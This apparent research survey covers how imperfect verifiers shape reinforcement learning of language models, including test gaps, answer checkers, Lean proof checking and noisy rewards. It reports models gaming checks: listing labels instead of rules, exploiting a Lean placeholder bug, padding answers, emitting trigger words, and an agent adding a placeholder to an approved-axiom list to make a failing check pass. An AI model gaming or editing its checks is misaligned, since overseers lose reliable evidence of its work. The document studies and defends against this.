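A learned model can also help with judging without deciding the verdict. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, this is the basis of a training method for outputs that have to meet many requirements. A biography, for example, is accurate only if every fact in it is right. If R(c) is 1 when an output meets requirement c and 0 when it doesn't, the reward for meeting all of them is

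min over c of R(c)

which is 0 as soon as one requirement fails. Checking every requirement is expensive for a biography and impossible for a program with endlessly many possible inputs.

The method therefore trains a second language model, the critic, to find the requirement most likely to fail. For a biography, the critic picks one suspicious fact, and an outside validator checks it against Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the fact is wrong, the writer gets 1 if it is right, and the other model gets 0. For code, the critic proposes a test case instead. A poor critic may overlook an error, but its approval does not determine whether a statement is true.

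Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies and measured the share of facts that were correct.

| Training reward | Correct facts | Validator checks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.3% | – |
| Learned reward model | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic and validator | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The policy trained on the learned reward model moved steadily away from its starting point without a matching gain in accuracy. The policy trained with the critic and validator became more accurate as it moved.

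The validator was essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones in a test with the smaller Qwen3-4B, training lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 60.7%. The critic also had to keep learning. With a frozen critic, 82.5% of the policy's facts were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with a learning critic, but only because the policy wrote fewer facts. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the policy trained with a learning critic gave 21.6. The percentage of correct facts is itself a proxy, which a policy can easily raise by leaving facts out.

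In the biography experiments, Wu and colleagues used FactScore both as the validator and to measure final accuracy, so some of the improvement could come from exploiting FactScore's mistakes. The code experiments are a more independent test because they measured results on separate benchmarks. The critic method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base from 50.8 to 53.2, while training on a fixed set of tests raised it to 52.3 and training with a learned reward model lowered it to 49.1.

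## Code tests, answer checks and proofs: exact rules for part of the goal

Running a program on a test case gives an exact verdict, but only for that test case. This is enough for some tasks, such as predicting what a short Python program prints. The rules of Python define what the program does, so it has one correct output as long as it finishes and doesn't use random numbers or outside data. For this task, the interpreter defines the correct answer, as the win condition of Go defines who wins.

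Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. One test checks that [1, 2, 3] gives 3, and another that [4, 9] gives 9. A function that returns the last number passes both tests, but it gives 4 for [9, 4]. Python ran the function correctly each time, but the tests cover only two lists, and the designer wanted a function that works on every list. A test suite is therefore a proxy for a program's correctness, however exact each test is.

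How much extra tests help depends on the fault. If a faulty program fails on a share f of all inputs, n randomly chosen tests all miss the fault with probability

(1 − f)^n

If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will miss the fault 37% of the time, and 500 will miss it less than 1% of the time. If it fails on one input in a million, 500 tests will miss the fault 99.95% of the time. Testing every input is usually impossible. Even a function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs.

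Other exact judges have similar gaps.

| Judge | What it settles | What the designer usually wants |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter, when the task is to predict an output | what the program outputs | the same |
| Unit tests | whether the outputs are right on chosen inputs | right outputs on all inputs |
| Answer checker | whether the final answer matches the reference | a right answer reached by sound reasoning |
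| Constraint checker | whether a text meets a formal constraint | a good answer that also meets the constraint |
| Proof checker | whether a proof establishes a formal statement | a solution to the original problem |

### A rule about trains and a list of trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied such a gap in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using puzzles about trains. Each puzzle gives facts about some trains, such as the colour of each car, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a minimal logical rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A shortcut is to list the labels, as in "train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound".

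The same rule can be written in many ways, so the checker applies the submitted rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones, rather than comparing the text with a reference answer. Both the rule and the list pass this check, although the instructions ask for the underlying pattern.

Helff and colleagues tell them apart by renaming every train and car but keeping the colours and other attributes. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, the rule still works because t1 carries a red car, but the list fails because it doesn't mention t1. An answer that passes with the original names but fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut.

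Some lists are harder to spot by eye. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other cars, each named individually. This looks like a general rule, but it also fails when the cars are renamed.

The table gives results for OpenAI models on 1,000 puzzles. The second column is the share of the hardest 250 puzzles each model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming.

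| Model | Hardest puzzles solved | Shortcuts in all puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 84 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |

For GPT-5 mini at high effort, the breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 shortcuts. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may spend some of their extra computing on finding shortcuts. But GPT-5 mini also solved far more puzzles properly at high effort, so it didn't use the extra computing only to game the check.

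The incentive to list the labels instead of finding the rule is strongest on hard puzzles, as with tampering in Countdown-Code. Listing the labels passes every time, while a policy that tries to find the rule and succeeds in 44% of cases earns less than half as much reward.

None of the tested models that Helff and colleagues took to be trained without RLVR produced shortcuts. GPT-5 mini at low effort and two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR also produced none, so the link with RLVR is not perfect. Olmo 3.1, which had longer reinforcement learning than the Olmo 3 model of the same size, produced 13 shortcuts. Helff and colleagues had to presume the training method for OpenAI's models.

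A controlled training experiment gives better evidence of cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters for about 500 steps, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. With the label check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and by step 500 they differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check, the difference stayed near zero. This was one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the result is hard to explain by anything other than the choice of checker.

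Renaming removes only the shortcuts that depend on names. A model could still list the eastbound trains by describing each one's full combination of colours and other attributes, and joining the descriptions with "or". This list would still work after renaming because the attributes don't change. Testing the rule on new trains would expose many such lists, since a new eastbound train might match none of the descriptions.

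### Wrong programs that pass their tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of tasks in which a model repairs bugs in real software projects, and a repair counts as correct if it passes the tests. Gupta and Joshi report an audit by Rajan (2026), who used an automated attacker to search for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed. The attacker found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and for 28.5% with repeated attempts. On R2E-Gym, another collection of coding tasks, it succeeded on at least 25%.

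These percentages count tasks with at least one such patch, and most wrong patches on those tasks may still fail. The number of exploitable tasks still matters for training, because a policy attempts each task many times and receives reward for any patch that passes.

Expanded test sets show how much the original ones missed. HumanEval is a set of short Python problems that researchers long used to compare models. Gupta and Joshi report that Liu and co-authors (2023) expanded its tests 80-fold, which lowered models' scores by up to 19.3–28.9%. Liu and co-authors also found errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

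A larger test set can also reject correct programs. For MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that expanded tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. The expanded tests had presumably required behaviour that the problem descriptions did not clearly specify. If the expanded tests are too strict, the share of programs on which the two test suites disagree therefore overstates the original suite's false positives.

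Generating more tests with a language model carries the same risk. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference patch. A loop that ran each proposed repair in an isolated environment before accepting it worked much better, repairing 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for a total of $3.60.

Developers can also focus this effort on the worst test suites. For MBPP, Gupta and Joshi report that 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict which suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs. This takes few resources compared with training, but it depends on the samples resembling the programs the policy will later write.

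### Right answers that fail and bad reasoning that passes

A checker for mathematics usually tests only the final answer. If a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, it gets 1/4, which happens to be correct, so it receives full reward. The same method turns 36/62 into 3/2, when the correct value is 18/31. A large and varied set of problems would penalize the method on average, but the method would still earn reward wherever it happened to work.

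A blind guess earns reward less often when there are more possible answers. It succeeds half the time on a yes-or-no question, a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options, and once in a thousand times on an AIME problem, whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A correct answer is therefore much better evidence of reasoning when there are many possible answers.

When the aim is only a correct final answer, rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong one. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, at least 99% of the maths answers these checkers accepted were correct. Their usual mistake was to reject correct answers. Another audit, by Xu and co-authors (2026), found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Most often, these were rejected because the answer differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation.

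A checker's settings can greatly affect which correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Xin (2026) that tested four configurations of widely used checkers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration accepted 53.8% of them and another 95.2%. Two configurations of a single software library disagreed on 49.9%. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures on answers in a format it was supposed to support. Two developers could therefore use the same library on the same problems and give quite different rewards.

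Xin also found a configuration that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in ten thousand would have this effect. Such a tolerance is sensible for a measurement but not for a counting problem, where 12,346 is wrong if the answer is 12,345. A policy can't easily exploit this, because it has to get very close to the right answer.

Sometimes the reference answer is wrong, so even a perfect comparison gives the wrong reward. Gupta and Joshi report that a check of database-query problems found annotation errors in 62% of the sample. Better matching cannot fix these errors, so someone has to correct the references.

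Developers can add a language model as a second judge to recover correct answers that the rules reject. Xu and co-authors did this with TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that checks only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. TinyV improved the trained model's results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. But it can also accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported how often this happens.

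### Exact checks on only part of an answer

Requests to a chatbot often combine a question with a constraint, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A program can check the constraint exactly but not the quality of the answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When asked a question with no constraint, the model gave an explanation that language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required the response to include exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave this full credit, while the judges rated it 2.

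Yoon and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with the constraint checks as the reward. Averaged over five set-ups, the share of constraints met on the IFBench test set rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the rating of answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Every set-up showed this trade-off. The checks worked as written, but they did not measure answer quality, and training on them made it worse.

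Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, uses the model as it was before reinforcement learning to estimate whether a response still addresses the question. For each request, this original model writes one response with the constraint and one without. CALIF then computes the likelihood of each under the original model, given the question alone. These two values normally serve as a lower and an upper bound. During training, a response that meets at least one constraint receives a small bonus if its likelihood falls between the bounds. It receives only the ordinary reward if its likelihood is below the lower bound, and no reward if it is above the upper bound.

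The upper bound is necessary because likelihood is also a proxy. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, the policy produced highly predictable text such as repeated phrases. With both bounds, quality averaged 4.59, slightly above its starting value, and the share of constraints met rose to 34.64%, a smaller gain than from training on the checks alone. A language model rated the quality, so the ratings could also contain errors, but the policy did not train on them.

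### Testing the checker before training

Software developers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many unusual or malformed inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to verifiers. The method starts with tasks whose answers are known and generates responses with typical faults, such as two contradictory final answers. It then runs each response through the verifier and a stricter version of it. A developer can look for the cause wherever the verifier accepts a response that the stricter version rejects.

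Ray tried this on small verifiers with deliberate bugs. One accepted any maths response whose first number was correct, even if the final answer was wrong, and passed 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. Rejecting contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical comparison reduced it to 0. For code, the buggy verifier accepted programs that merely printed the expected text, and passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Checking the function's return value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0.

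Measuring each change separately shows which repair helped. Without this, a developer might have credited the contradiction check for an improvement that came from the marked final answer. The zeros apply only to the generated cases. Ray also designed the bugs, the cases and the stricter verifiers, so these results give little evidence of how common such bugs are in practice.

Ray also tested math-verify, a popular checker, which accepted 10 of the 60 responses that Ray counted as wrong. All ten mentioned the right value in a sentence but did not give it in the final-answer format that Ray required, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the task's instructions. A stricter checker based on the mathematics library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all the responses, while math-verify could read 90%.

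A checker can also have a low false positive rate because it fails to read the responses. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty commands for calling other software. It failed to read any of them, so it never checked for the faults. Fuzzing results therefore need to include correct responses as well as wrong ones, and to count unreadable responses separately from those the checker evaluated.

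### What Lean proves

Proof checkers are much harder to satisfy by luck, because they check every step. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final checking, but someone first has to translate the original problem into Lean's formal language. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examines errors in this translation and in the software around the kernel.

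A problem in a collection called FormalMath shows how small a mistake can be. It defines two sets of numbers, where a and b are positive whole numbers:

M = all values of a² + 1

N = all values of b² − 4b + 5

The problem is to prove that M is part of N, which is true because N contains every number in M, and also 1. The translation uses Lean's natural numbers, which have no negative values, so any subtraction that would go below zero gives 0. For b = 1, ordinary arithmetic gives 1 − 4 + 5 = 2, but Lean gives 0 + 5 = 5. In the translated version, the smallest number in N is 5, while M still contains 2. The translated statement is therefore false, so no prover can earn a reward for it with a valid proof.

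Other translations make the problem too easy. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires solvers to prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal. In several versions of a collection called miniF2F, the Lean statement contains only the inequality, so a prover can skip the equality cases.

A statement can also contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. An earlier version of a problem in CombiBench described a word that repeats after N letters and after no smaller number, but didn't exclude zero from the smaller numbers. Every word matches itself when shifted by zero letters, so no word could meet the description, and a prover could reach the conclusion without doing the intended mathematics. The maintainers have since corrected the problem.

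Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections, with 10,318 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these warnings, they had a machine-checkable proof of the defect, such as a counterexample. Many problems appear in several versions, and one problem can cause more than one warning, so these counts don't give an error rate. One collection, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398 proven defects, including 199 cases where the checks found an unproved statement that Lean treats as an axiom.

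Defects in problem statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements on which two provers had scored zero. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. They also tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet, and scores fell because the collection had contained statements weaker than the original problems. In training, a prover would waste attempts on the unprovable statements and be rewarded for proving the wrong thing on the weakened ones.

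AI provers have also exposed such mistakes. A system called Aristotle proved the Lean version of Problem 124, one of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It succeeded because the statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed. This suggests that a surprisingly easy proof is a good reason to reread the statement.

Checking translations automatically is difficult because it requires understanding the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to compare problems with their translations and look for errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so people still had to review them. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) describes using automatic checks on every task and comparing translations by hand only where the risk of error seemed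 high.

### A prover that exploited a bug in Lean

A proof checker can also accept an invalid proof if the software around its kernel has a bug. The best-documented case involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 otherwise. The version with 7 billion parameters solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the version with 671 billion had not. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* reports that the smaller model often used certain results about the sizes of sets, and presents this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

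At least some of these proofs were invalid. Lean normally produces a warning when a proof contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, so evaluation software can reject the result. The command `apply?`, which searches Lean's library for a useful result, could insert a placeholder without this warning. If the proof also contained a certain kind of type error, Lean stopped before sending the theorem to the kernel but reported no problem.

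One of the affected proofs was meant to show that a product a × b is at most n. The model restated the inequality in terms of set sizes and wrote `apply?` in place of the main argument. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identified at least three such proofs, two on PutnamBench and one on miniF2F, and report that Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20. In these cases the theorem never reached the kernel, so the kernel had not accepted a false argument.

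Vamshi and Yang (2026) credit Ren and colleagues with documenting the bug and measure its effect on results in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. They used Lean 4.15, where the same trick still worked. Their software checked that each proof compiled and did not openly contain the placeholder. They then used Lean to list every axiom the proof depended on, including sorryAx, the axiom behind the placeholder. The table shows how many of 659 PutnamBench problems the 7-billion-parameter prover appeared to solve before and after this audit.

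| Method | Attempts per problem | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Writing whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With tree search and 128 attempts, 19 of the 44 apparent solutions relied on the placeholder. Vamshi and Yang caution against attributing the higher count to the search method, because the prover already tended to use the placeholder.

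The audit found no such proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a Kimina prover. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases reward, but this result suggests that such exploitation is not inevitable. No one has traced how DeepSeek's prover learned the trick. Its developers repeatedly added Lean-accepted proofs to its training examples, so a few false successes could have spread this way.

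The most direct fix is to make the audit part of the reward, so that a proof gets no reward if it depends on an unapproved axiom. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend using an up-to-date version of Lean and restricting `native_decide`, a shortcut that makes a proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. The list of approved axioms needs protection too. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that an agent added the placeholder to that list to make a failing check pass, and that an audit detected the change fourteen minutes later.

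An axiom audit still misses an assumption written into the theorem. If a prover can change "B is true" to "if A, then B is true", it may produce a valid proof that uses no forbidden axiom, even though nobody has proved A. The judge therefore has to compare the proved theorem with its own copy of the statement, and someone has to check that this copy expresses the original problem.

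## Which errors in a judge a model learns to exploit

Of the three audited provers, only DeepSeek's exploited the placeholder bug in Lean. The harm from a judge's error depends on whether training leads the policy to exploit it, so the judge's error rate alone is a poor predictor of harm.

### Random and systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. For example, a judge makes random errors if it accepts one in ten wrong answers regardless of their content. An error is systematic if it depends on the question or on some feature of the output, such as when a judge accepts every answer that contains a certain word.

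Random errors occur at the same rate throughout training because the policy can't cause or prevent them. The rate of systematic errors can change a great deal. If only one answer in a thousand contains a word that triggers a judge's error at first, the judge seems nearly perfect, but the policy may learn to use that word every time.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is 0.6, where a perfect judge would give 1. In general, it is

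J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

where FP and FN are the false positive and false negative rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the average reward of an answer is

J · (true reward) + FP

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant FP and leaves the true reward multiplied by J. It also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too, so the advantages aren't simply multiplied by J. In this example, if half the answers in a large group are right, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers falls from 2 to about 1.22.

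Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict the course of training. In their simplest model, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and noise only delays this. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect judge. If J is zero, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, and the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more and take over.

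Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipped the test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

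The change is in the predicted direction. The claim that noise affects only the speed is harder to confirm, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended after 1,410 steps. These runs also had no penalty for drifting from the reference copy. With that penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a smaller J permanently leaves more wrong answers.

At J = 0.3, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives. Dividing by σ may partly explain this. When right answers are rare, a judge that accepts no wrong answers gives few rewards, so σ is small and each reward produces a large advantage. A judge that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives many rewards, so the rewards for right answers stand out less.

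### How much noise training has survived

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of responses. With results reversed in up to 20% of groups, the average score stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached without noise. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 at 30%, and performance fell sharply at 40%. Each setting had only three to six runs, so the uncertainty is considerable. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

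Reversing the results of single responses lowered the score more than reversing those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score averaged 86.4% with single responses reversed, 89.1% with whole groups reversed and 90.0% without noise. J is 0.8 in both noisy cases, so it doesn't account for the difference. If all eight responses in a group are right, reversing the whole group gives each of them a reward of 0, so the advantages stay at zero and the policy doesn't change. Reversing only one of them gives that response an advantage of about −2.65, so the update discourages a right answer.

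Models also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and co-authors flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and co-authors found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They did not clip the updates in training, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the loss may come from the lack of clipping.

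A developer who knows the error rates can correct for random errors. Cai and colleagues replace each reward r with (r − FP)/J. In the first example, an accepted answer then counts as 1.5 and a rejected one as about −0.17, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, because shifting and rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, so they use the corrected values in place of the advantages. A second version needs only the false negative rate, which they estimate by having a small language model recheck some rejected answers. Both versions improved training under noise, but their guarantees assume that the errors don't depend on what the answer contains.

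### How a rare trigger can take over

In a hypothetical case, a judge correctly grades a policy's honest attempts, 60% of which pass. The judge also accepts every response that contains a certain trigger, though all such responses are wrong. At first the policy uses the trigger once in 1,000 responses.

Suppose each kind of response grows in proportion to its reward above the average. A triggered response earns 1 and an honest one 0.6 on average, so the triggered share x follows

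dx/dt = 0.4 · x(1 − x)

The ratio of triggered to honest responses starts at 1/999 and grows as e^(0.4t). It reaches 1 after ln(999)/0.4, or about 17 time units.

| Time | Triggered responses | Average reward | Responses that are right | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.60 | 59.9% | 0.998 |
| 10 | 5.2% | 0.62 | 56.9% | 0.88 |
| 17.3 | 50% | 0.80 | 30% | 0.29 |
| 25 | 95.7% | 0.98 | 2.6% | 0.02 |

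J starts close to 1 and never turns negative, yet accuracy collapses. The rule that a positive J leads to learning assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Here the judge always accepts certain wrong answers, and the policy can shift to those.

This illustration makes a takeover look easier than it often is. Its growth rule corresponds to the equation Rad and colleagues give for GRPO with a penalty on drift. Their equation for plain GRPO has an extra factor that slows the growth of rare behaviour, so the same trigger would need more than a thousand time units to overtake. The illustration also keeps honest attempts at 60%, whereas a policy that learns quickly may pass almost every time by honest work before the trigger spreads. The trigger then offers little extra reward.

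### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could add errors to the judge on purpose and still measure the models' true accuracy. The table gives the accuracy on new sums.

| Judge used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
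|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

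Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, though OLMo had not caught up when the judge rejected half of its right answers. A model can avoid systematic false negatives by changing how it writes. In an extreme test where the judge rejected every right answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that kept the language-detection software from recognizing them as English. Both then got better at arithmetic.

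Training plateaued when the judge accepted near misses. By about step 50, the judge accepted almost every answer, so the responses in a group all earned the same reward and the policy could learn nothing more from them. Accuracy did not fall, because getting close to the right answer takes much the same work as getting it exactly right.

Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted answers, so that the judge accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This judge made fewer errors at the start of training but produced a worse policy, especially with OLMo. The one-sided range seems to have pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

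The two trigger words had very different effects because the policy used them in different kinds of response. It put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution, and most of its arithmetic remained correct. Once nearly every response contained the word, solving more sums earned no further reward, so accuracy stalled. With "python", the policy wrote code for the sum that it could not run and then made up the output, so each reward for the word also rewarded guessing. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

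### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain t

where A* is the advantage an output would have if a perfect judge had assigned the rewards. Take a group of four answers, two right and two wrong, with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only the right answers contain the trigger, C is +1. If only the wrong ones contain it, C is −1. If one of each contains it, C is 0.

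They then trained OLMo about sixty more times, each time with a judge that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
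| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Under the first judge in the table, the policy just repeated its instructions, which contain the phrase "reason step by". Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded and did little harm, even though the judge rewarded them every time. This goes against the simple takeover illustration, presumably because honest work improved before these phrases could spread. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct solutions and led to a plateau.

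A trigger also has to work reliably for a model to learn to exploit it. When the judge accepted "python" outputs only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger.

The conditional advantage depends on the model as well as the judge. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the judge that ruined the other two models did not harm it. To calculate the conditional advantage, a developer needs correct verdicts on a sample of outputs, and those verdicts may be expensive.

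### Padding an explanation

A judge may have to assess a model's reasons as well as its answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found that a program can assess reasons exactly when the task uses access-control rules, which allow or block a request depending on ten features such as the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out which features account for each decision.

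The model had to explain a decision by citing the relevant features. Its true reward was the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of necessary features it cited), minus small deductions for faults such as excessive length. Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model on several flawed versions of this reward.

One flawed judge checked only whether the cited features were enough to guarantee the decision. If three features guarantee it, adding five irrelevant ones doesn't change this judge's reward, but precision falls to 3/8 and the true reward drops from 1 to about 0.55. The policy trained with this judge learned to cite more features than necessary. Its proxy reward reached 0.940 while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871 on average.

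Another judge checked only the decision, which the model almost always got right. In 137 of 150 training steps, every response earned full reward, so those steps gave no signal. The true reward ended at 0.714, slightly below where it started.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested each judge before training by giving it pairs of explanations and counting how often it preferred the worse one, with a tie counting as half. The decision-only judge scored 0.504, about chance, and the judge vulnerable to padding scored 0.208. They also recorded whether each judge tended to score explanations too high or too low. These measures, together with a short trial of how often the reward reached its maximum, predicted the kind of failure that followed but did not reliably predict its size. In ten further runs with different models and settings, the judge vulnerable to padding always did some harm, but the amount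 varied.

### Wrong programs that did not spread

A real test suite's errors are systematic, since a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether policies exploit these errors by training copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 MBPP problems. Some copies earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and others for passing about a hundred extra tests per problem instead.

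The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. When scored on new problems with the extra tests, the two groups differed by only 0.20 points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. Zhang judged 47.6% of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests to be genuinely wrong, so the weaker tests rewarded many real mistakes without making the policy noticeably worse.

The share of rewarded mistakes stayed level from the first training steps, even in a run twice as long. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have kept existing mistakes instead of teaching the policy to look for weak tests. The weakness of each problem's tests, estimated from programs sampled before training, had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that training later rewarded. Results were broadly similar for two other small models. These experiments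 covered only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for a few hundred steps, so a larger model might still find something to exploit.

### Mistakes shared by many questions

*Wrong the Same Way*, by Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), offers an explanation for why some errors spread and others don't. Its starting point is the best policy for a reward with a drift penalty, which has the form

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

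where π_ref is the reference policy, r(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Two answers with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, a wrong answer that the judge accepts 10% of the time, and rejected answers otherwise. With a very weak penalty, the best policy gives the right answer 80% of the time and the accepted wrong one 20%. The mistake is now twice as common, but it still makes up a fifth of accepted answers, as it did at the start.

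In real training, a network uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one question also affects its answers to others. If the judge accepts a kind of wrong answer on one question but rejects it on many others, the updates from those other questions discourage it everywhere. If the judge accepts it on most questions, the updates reinforce one another and the model learns to give it.

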